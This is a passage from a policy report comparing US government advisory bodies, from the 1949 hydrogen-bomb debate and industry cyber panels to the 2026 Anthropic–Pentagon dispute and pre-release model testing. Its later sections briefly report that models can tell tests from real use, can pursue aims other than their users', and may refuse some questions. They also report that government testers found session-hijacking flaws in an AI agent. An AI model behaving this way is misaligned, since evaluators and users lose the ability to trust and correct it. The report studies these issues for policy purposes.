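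Nobody at the meeting supported an all-out programme. Glenn Seaborg, who was in Europe, had written beforehand that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced". They expected American restraint to set an example, and if the Soviet Union built the weapon anyway, they thought America's existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the super bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one. They thought America would probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. All eight also recommended studying how to make more fissionable material and working harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

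This was more than the scientific and technical advice the law asked for, and a critic could fairly say that physicists had no special authority on genocide or Soviet intentions. The commissioners faced the same difficulty. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman their views in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (November 1949). They wrote that they would be remiss if they discussed only cost and feasibility. Henry Smyth, the only physicist among them, admitted he was "keenly aware of [his] lack of special competence in this field" even after eight years of thinking about such questions.

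The commission normally decided for itself, after consulting the Pentagon, whether to develop a new type of weapon, but it thought this one too important to decide alone. It was also running out of time, because members of the Joint Committee had come back from the laboratories enthusiastic and their chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, planned a special meeting within weeks. The civilian commissioners therefore took the question to the president themselves, so the military never had to use its right of appeal.

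The five commissioners disagreed. Lilienthal, Smyth and Sumner Pike advised against the bomb. Lilienthal argued that it would add nothing to American strength and would convince much of the world that the United States had resigned itself to war. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling such weapons and, if that failed, to build the bomb, provided the Pentagon agreed. Dean objected to renouncing a weapon before anyone had properly judged its military value, and thought renouncing it might give the Soviet Union a monopoly. Strauss also wanted to wait for the views of the State Department and the Pentagon before writing to Truman. The others thought it was up to the president to request those views.

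Truman gave the question to a special committee of the National Security Council made up of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defence Louis Johnson and Lilienthal. The National Security Council's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* explains that the president used this committee for directives that affected all three of their organisations. In January 1950, without waiting for the committee, Johnson sent Truman a paper from the Joint Chiefs, who favoured developing the bomb. Truman found the paper persuasive.

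The three men saw Truman together on 31 January, for about seven minutes. Lilienthal had signed their recommendation to go ahead but told the president that he had grave reservations. That day Truman announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman Library, 1950). He left the commission and the Pentagon to decide the scale and pace of the work jointly. Foster later reminded the other members of the special committee of this in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, when he was acting secretary of defence.

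Truman also ordered a general review of American strategy, which became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. The paper recommending the review had included the question of whether finding out if the bomb would work might prejudge "more fundamental decisions". This was a sensible question, because the only way to find out was to build one. Even so, the review and the weapons programme began at the same time.

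The physicist Herbert York, who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, judged the advice that Truman rejected to be basically correct. He gave this verdict in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, written after the government had declassified most of the 1949 report. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union did not match it until 1955, which suggests that the Americans could have waited a few years without falling dangerously behind. But Soviet scientists had started work before Truman's decision, so the hope that restraint would set an example looks much weaker than the claim that waiting was safe.

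### What happened to the dissenters

Lilienthal left the commission in February 1950, as he had already planned, and Dean succeeded him that summer. Oppenheimer's term on the General Advisory Committee ended in 1952. In 1953 William Borden wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Borden had been executive director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950), whose staff had studied the hydrogen bomb during the debate over it. Strauss now chaired the commission, which suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance and held a hearing in 1954.

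The formal charges covered Oppenheimer's past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints part of the questioning, in which the commission's lawyer quoted the 1949 annex and asked whether it had opposed only a crash programme. Oppenheimer answered that it had opposed the programme itself. The commissioners voted four to one to withdraw his clearance, with Smyth dissenting. The majority said they relied on Oppenheimer's character and associations rather than his opinions. In 2022 the US energy secretary cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

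Dissent did not ruin everyone who had signed the report. Rabi, who had called the weapon evil, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the committee. Still, any adviser who wrote a frank paper after 1954 had reason to think a lawyer might one day use it against them.

In 1947 the British government set up a Defence Research Policy Committee to advise on military research and direct it. Its chairmen included eminent government scientists such as Henry Tizard, John Cockcroft and Solly Zuckerman. The services and ministries typically ignored its advice, and ministers kept it largely out of the biggest project, the British atomic bomb. Oppenheimer's committee lost its argument, but the president at least had to hear it. Britain reformed its committee in 1963.

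### Companies at the table

In 1982 a court settlement was about to break up AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, so the government would soon need several companies' help to keep its communications working in a war. That September, President Reagan created the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC). His order allowed up to 30 members from the industry, who were to tell the president, among other things, whether proposed security measures were feasible (Reagan Library, 1982).

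CISA's *President’s National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee Charter* (2023) calls the committee's duties "solely advisory" and gives the government firm control over its work. The White House approves the subjects the committee studies. A federal official sets the agenda, attends every meeting and can end a meeting early. The president appoints the members and can dismiss them at will. The members give advice by consensus, which probably rules out anything that would seriously hurt one of their companies. They need to meet only once a year.

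The committee has still had some influence. In *Trump executive order renews efforts under national security advisory committee*, Friedman (2025) credits it with a significant role in the Biden administration's cyber policy and mentions its reports on software assurance and other subjects. President Trump extended the committee to September 2027 in *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (White House, 2025).

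The Enduring Security Framework, which dates from 2008-09, brings companies closer to military secrets. Its booklet (Enduring Security Framework, 2024) describes three levels. Chief executives set the framework's direction with the deputy secretaries of defence and homeland security and the director of national intelligence. Below them, the companies' technology chiefs meet the heads of the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber agency. Panels of specialists do the detailed work. Industry membership grew from 13 in 2010 to 34 in 2023. The NSA's *Enduring Security Framework* adds that the NSA, a Pentagon agency, provides the secretariat, which gives it a good deal of influence over what the companies see and discuss.

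In its early years the Framework flew chief executives to Washington two or three times a year and gave them one-day top-secret clearances. KUNC's *Cyber Briefings 'Scare The Bejeezus' Out Of CEOs* (2012) describes a session in spring 2010 at which officials told computer makers, "We can turn your computer into a brick." The makers already knew about a design flaw in their firmware, the basic software that controls a machine's hardware, but had not realised that an enemy could use it to destroy the machine. The officials had learned this by studying attacks. The companies then changed their designs.

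Nobody had to order the companies to do this, because no computer maker wants its products to stop working. The Framework could not have forced a reluctant company to act, and the companies could not have made the NSA reveal a flaw it preferred to keep for its own use. NSTAC has the same limits. Neither NSTAC nor the Framework can approve a product for sale or decide how the armed forces will use it.

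The Pentagon has its own advisory panel of outside experts, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, which replaced two older boards. It has 33 members, according to *DOW Names New Science, Technology & Innovation Board Members* (Edwards, 2026). Its first tasks concern a Pacific missile-testing site and faster software delivery.

Such partnerships can end abruptly. The Framework relied on the legal authority of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which let companies and officials meet in private. In March 2025 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, abolished the council. CISA's *Cross Sector* page shows that the agency archived the Framework's meeting agendas. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until it had legal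 protection again.

A replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived in July 2026. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* says that the new council is also exempt from the open-meetings law, and that the new secretary wanted to repair relations with companies that felt abandoned. Industries used to choose their own representatives, but the director of CISA now has the final say. FDD thinks this could help the government gather the right people quickly in an emergency, but warns that companies will share less if they do not trust the selection.

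### Where the comparison with AI fails

In 1950 the state owned the bomb programme. The law forbade anyone else to own a factory that could make enough fissionable material for a bomb, and the weapons laboratories worked under government contract. Once Truman had decided, he could direct the commission to begin. Scientists could refuse to take part, but they had no control over the plutonium. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, own their models and employ most of the people who understand them. A president who rejects a developer's safety judgement still needs the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

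That also makes the military's rights under the 1946 Act harder to copy. Congress could tell the commission to inform the officers because it had created the commission. A private company has trade secrets, foreign customers and shareholders, and it would want to know what the officers might do with the information.

The advisers' interests differ too. Oppenheimer's committee was not selling the hydrogen bomb, whereas an AI developer would be judging its own product and perhaps its competitors'. The telephone and computer companies also had commercial interests, but in the firmware case they and the government both wanted to remove the danger. Developers and governments would not agree so easily in a dispute over whether the military may use a model for a particular purpose. The hydrogen bomb also had no known civilian use, so giving it up would not have affected ordinary customers, but delaying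 an AI model may keep a useful tool from hospitals as well as from soldiers.

Information now often travels from companies to the government. In 2010 intelligence officials told computer makers how an enemy could wreck their machines. More recently, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA urged agencies to improve their encryption partly because of discoveries by frontier AI companies. Anthropic had announced that week that it had found a method quantum computers could use against codes designed to resist them. Officials said there was no immediate, widespread threat, but they were relying on the companies to report their models' findings.

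## What happened when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about safe use?

Anthropic let the American armed forces use its Claude models for most purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. In March 2026 it declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers. By September, according to a senior official, the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other companies' models. Two federal courts have since ruled on the label, one for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon.

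### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The four were to develop "agentic" systems, which carry out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic had already become the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*).

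The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. National security agencies used Claude Gov, a version of Claude with looser rules than the commercial one. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among the uses that Anthropic allowed. The rules had always prohibited the two uses that Anthropic later refused to allow, but they were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon apparently did not mind the rules at first, since it vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a top-secret facility clearance while they were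 in force.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

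Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent three months trading emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as too dangerous to use. Or he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national security requires, to obtain it without restrictions.

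Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. The government later conceded that no law supported this wider ban.

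Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon, and it later amended that agreement. In a memo to staff that the press published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

Michael set out the formal reasons for the designation in a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael, who was still negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

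### Moving to other suppliers

The Pentagon made agreements with eight other companies in May. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported Michael's estimate that 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on Maven, a battlefield data system from the contractor Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael, who had an obvious interest in praising the replacements, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

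Michael also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whatever happened with Anthropic, because the leading developer can change from month to month. This is a good argument for buying from several companies. Doing so would also let the Pentagon accept one company's refusal much more easily, which weakens the case for punishing it.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March.

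| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
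| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | The court's order bars enforcement | The designation stands; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the president's and Hegseth's measures on 26 March and struck them down in August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. Michael had written in his own memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to reply. She read the law as aimed at covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

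The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. The Associated Press story on myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the law applied to a supplier's actions whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law also required malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of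 War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

The courts could reach different results because the laws are worded differently, but they also drew opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motive from much the same evidence. The majority in Washington found that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and that the company's public advocacy played no part, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The two motives are hard to separate, since Anthropic's public argument was largely about why it refused the term. Still, the Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation, which is easier to explain if officials wanted to pressure the company than if they feared sabotage.

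Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no question of wide legal importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and out of its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

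### The case for the Pentagon

Commanders answer to an elected president and work within limits set by Congress and the courts, while a company answers to its owners. If a supplier forbids an operation that Congress has left lawful, it substitutes its own judgement for that of people whom voters can remove. Hegseth made this point angrily, writing that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes it more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of essential AI makes operations less certain if it keeps control over lawful uses.

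Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. The practical worry is that an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer. Somebody would also have to decide what the limits covered, such as whether they applied to software that defends a ship against small boats. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an important operation to fail.

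### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's first argument was that it knew how its models failed. In January Amodei wrote to Michael that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its understanding of the models and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in conducting operations. Models like Claude sometimes misjudge a situation or pursue something other than what their users want, which is more dangerous when they act with little supervision. An error that would only waste someone's time in a summary may kill the wrong people in an autonomous weapon. Amodei said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in such weapons.

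Anthropic believed that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law protected Americans less than it seemed to. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Finally, Anthropic argued that it was free not to sell. It had offered to leave in an orderly way, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, made military decisions. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes an October court filing in which seventeen former national security officials supported the company. They argued that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if the Pentagon could impose a designation over any safeguard it disliked.

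The Pentagon's case is strongest against a supplier that wants to keep a military contract while limiting lawful operations, and much weaker against one that offers to leave. Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and by September it had largely done so. Its lawyers replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not cover cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor and Claude was part of another company's product. This is a reasonable concern, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memo, and Lin pointed to existing rules that restrict subcontractors.

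### The Pentagon and the NSA

On 7 April, about a month after the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software. The company had kept Mythos from the public over safety concerns and had briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside it could use the model. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. Around the same time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it, according to press reports that Lin cites. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* then reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation.

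NASA was free to take part because Lin had suspended the president's ban in March, and the surviving designation covered only Pentagon work. But that designation did cover the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. The phase-out allowed Pentagon offices to keep using Claude for six months, but adopting a new Anthropic model runs against the purpose of a phase-out. If the reports are right, the Pentagon's strategy was divided, with one part removing Anthropic as a supplier while another was starting to depend on it.

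Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that it never really feared sabotage. Another explanation, which also leaves the policy inconsistent, is that the offices had different jobs, as Graham Allison's account of bargaining officials would suggest. Hegseth's office wanted contracts without vendors' limits, while the NSA wanted to find software flaws before its opponents did. Cyber defence was neither of the two uses Anthropic had refused, so the NSA could use Mythos for it without joining the dispute.

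### The export-control order of June

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it thought Anthropic had put too few limits on them, whereas Hegseth had accused the company of putting too many on its models. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone until 1 July.

The reasons for the order are less clear than its effects. Anthropic replied that models already on sale could do what had alarmed officials, which implies that officials feared a particular ability. The use of export controls suggests that they feared what foreigners would do with it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* calls the action "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious" and objects that the government used export law to stop Americans from using an American model at home. The order did have that effect,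 though it was about foreign nationals. The article dates the order to 21 June, but Conner's analysis of the government's licensing powers gives 12 June.

The same article points out that Anthropic had long urged governments to create an authority "with teeth" that could block unsafe models. It suggests that the company might now get one, because the industry wanted a more predictable process. But Anthropic could support such an authority and still object to this order, because a company that doesn't know exactly what officials fear can't easily fix the problem or show them they are mistaken.

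### What could a coordinating body have settled?

Amodei and Michael wrote to each other for three months, and Amodei met Hegseth in person, so lack of contact was not the main problem. But the two sides had no agreed account of some basic facts.

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic told the court that a model does not change after the Pentagon installs it, that the company cannot access it there, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. The government then abandoned the claim, and Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if officials had asked. A coordinating body with a few engineers could probably have corrected it in an afternoon.

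A secretariat's minutes might have prevented other misunderstandings. Michael treated Anthropic's remark about telephone calls as a demand to approve operations, while Lin described it as an offer to allow exceptions. Accounts also conflict over an overseas operation that press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. According to Steptoe's summary of the appeals ruling, Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would break its terms of use. According to Lin, an executive asked a software supplier about the operation, nobody recorded what the concern was, and Amodei later told the Pentagon he had no objection. The appeals court also relied on Claude's refusal to answer some questions from researchers at one agency. Lin reports that the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that it was using the commercial version, and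 that Anthropic had worked with the government to solve the problem.

It would have been harder to settle whether Anthropic might secretly train its objections into a future model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the appeals court found it enough that the company trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. Lin answered that the Pentagon tested every model and had not shown that its tests were inadequate. She may have trusted testing too much, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. But that problem also applies to OpenAI's and xAI's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

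Whether a model is reliable enough for autonomous weapons is partly a question of fact. Developers and officers could have agreed on a trial in which Claude had to tell armed fighters from civilians in recorded footage, then compared its errors with those of trained soldiers. They would still have had to decide how many errors were too many. Anthropic's objection was that current models weren't reliable enough, so good results might have changed its mind. They would not have removed its objection to domestic surveillance, because a more capable model could watch more people. The body's lawyers could have listed what current law allowed, which would at least have shown how much the Pentagon would lose by accepting the limit, but only Congress could change the law that Anthropic thought was out of date.

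The two sides also disagreed about who had the right to decide. An advisory body could have proposed a compromise, such as exceptions agreed in advance for emergencies, and Michael's email of 4 March suggests that they were not far from a deal. But an advisory body could not have made Hegseth accept a supplier's limit or made Anthropic give one up. An executive body could have forced either outcome only if one side had agreed beforehand to be outvoted on the question they were fighting about, and neither would have had much reason to join on those terms.

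The body might have been more useful in June. If officials feared an ability that other models already had, testers could have given Fable 5 and its competitors the same tasks and compared the results before Commerce acted. Withdrawing Fable 5 alone would have achieved little if the competitors had done as well, but if they had done clearly worse, Anthropic would have had a good reason to withdraw it voluntarily.

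## What can the US government learn about a model before release?

The US government can examine a frontier model before its release if the developer agrees. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process centred on a secret test of models' cyber abilities. The government has refused to publish the rules of this process. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, can also study several developers' models under separate agreements. Officials can therefore learn a good deal about whether a new model would help hackers, but they have weaker means of finding out about other dangers.

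This process was not yet in operation when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models on 12 June. Agencies had until 1 August to design it.

### What the order provides

The order gave the design work to the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA). They had to consult White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier draft gave Commerce a role without mentioning NIST. The final text, printed in the Federal Register, does not name CAISI, although CAISI already had testing agreements with developers.

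The process starts with the classified cyber benchmark. The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean setting the threshold for a covered frontier model, deciding which models cross it, or both. Either way, as the law firm Ropes & Gray stresses in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA is well placed to judge a hacking tool because it breaks into foreign networks itself, but this also means it has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws.

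Under the order, a developer may ask whether a model under development would be covered. It may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", meaning selected outside organisations that get it before the public. News reports often wrongly describe this as 30 days before public release. The draft order allowed 90 days, which *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* describes as longer than a product cycle.

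The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. The conditions on use could determine whether the NSA may only test a model during those 30 days or may also use it in its own work.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. One aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have the same model. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

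The clause against licensing restricts only how officials can use this part of the order. A later section preserves every legal power that agencies already had, so the Commerce Department's export controls did not contradict the text. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so if the government kept a model for 40 days, the developer would have to rely on whatever agreement it had signed.

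The order has no rule for what happens if the tests go badly. Formally, the process produces information, and the developer still decides whether to release the model.

### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model before officials had finished the framework, but the release followed much the same route.

| Step | What the order provides | What happened with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
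| The developer contacts the government | Voluntary | OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's abilities |
| The NSA director decides whether the model is covered | A classified benchmark | No public decision |
| The government examines the model | Up to 30 days before partners get it | No public dates |
| Trusted partners get early access | The developer and the government choose them together | A small group from 26 June, with the names shared with the government |
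| The public gets access | Nothing | Reported approval on 8 July, release on 9 July |

OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the "bad news" that it would begin with a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI added that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The model came out the next day (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

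The public therefore waited 13 days for a model that OpenAI's partners already had. The order gives officials time with a model before the partners receive it, but it does not provide for officials to approve the later public release.

Government records give some idea of how officials and developers jointly choose partners. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises an index that the government produced in a lawsuit. The index lists 28 messages to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, each naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists received for national security purposes, so developers apparently propose their own customers and officials clear them. The first message went out the day before GPT-5.6's limited launch and may have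 concerned that model or Anthropic's Mythos 5, which also became available again to approved organisations first.

### The unpublished framework

The finished framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Officials presented it on 4 August to companies including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that morning that leading developers had not yet seen the details. But tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Both could be right if the companies had seen only the draft.

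Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that some people in the industry felt they had received little guidance even after the meeting. Others told her this was natural for a framework that would change with the technology. She also reports that the framework exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, although officials were considering whether to include them.

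In August, a White House official told reporters that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, arguing that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This seems to conflict with the official's description of the framework as unclassified, though parts of the document may be classified because they refer to the benchmark. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

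There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, because its tasks might show adversaries which attacks worry American officials, and a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted in Mitchell's report that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. An enemy would probably gain little from knowing how many days a review takes or whether a developer can appeal, but a small developer that officials did not invite has to decide whether to take part without having read the terms.

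Secrecy also affects cooperation with allies. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, some of which run their own tests before release. If it does, American officials would lose a second opinion on those models.

### What CAISI can find out

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Other leading developers have since joined. The agreements are voluntary and cover safety risks in general, so CAISI can look for dangers that the NSA's benchmark leaves out.

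This kind of testing can produce quick results. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's attack, which worked about half the time, could have let an outsider take over the session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The company and the government both wanted the flaws fixed, as was the case when officials briefed computer makers in 2010.

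CAISI would struggle to do much more of this. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

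Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI, so the details are uncertain. Critics fear that political staff will alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen. It is useful for a finding to reach the president quickly, but unless it is published, neither Congress nor a rival agency can tell whether someone changed it.

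Even with more money, testers would still lack a standard way to check AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether it made the right booking and would miss a serious mistake along the way. Outside firms do some of the testing, but developers decide how much those firms can see. Trump is also asking companies to police themselves under a voluntary accord, and Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn wonders what role is left for government testing.

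In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security formed an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and other companies, along with public officials and academics. The board published recommendations in November, and in January 2025 the new administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees.

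The other body, the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), had only government members. The AI Safety Institute chaired it from November 2024. Experts from the Pentagon, the Energy Department's laboratories and several other agencies were to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers. The taskforce has received little public attention since the Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025.

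### The clearinghouse for software flaws

On 14 July 2026 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that the June order had called for. The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it with companies. The White House (2026) wants it to rank flaws for repair and to keep organisations from unknowingly duplicating one another's software scans.

Officials could learn something about models from the clearinghouse, even though it does not test them. A sudden rise in reports of one kind of hard-to-find flaw would suggest that some model had learned to find it.

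The project seems smaller than the announcement implied. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says it runs on VINCE, an existing platform for reporting flaws, rather than the broader system the White House described in July. Commentators doubt that the team behind the platform can handle the number of flaws that AI finds, and question the Treasury's authority to coordinate the work.

Companies' willingness to share depends partly on a 2015 law that protects them from liability when they pass on information about cyber threats. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) cites a senior official who said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Congress had extended the protections only to 30 September, and in August the House and Senate passed different bills on whether to extend them again. The terms on which companies take part are unclear, because Protect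 Democracy asked for them but the government's index lists no such document.

### The memorandum on military AI

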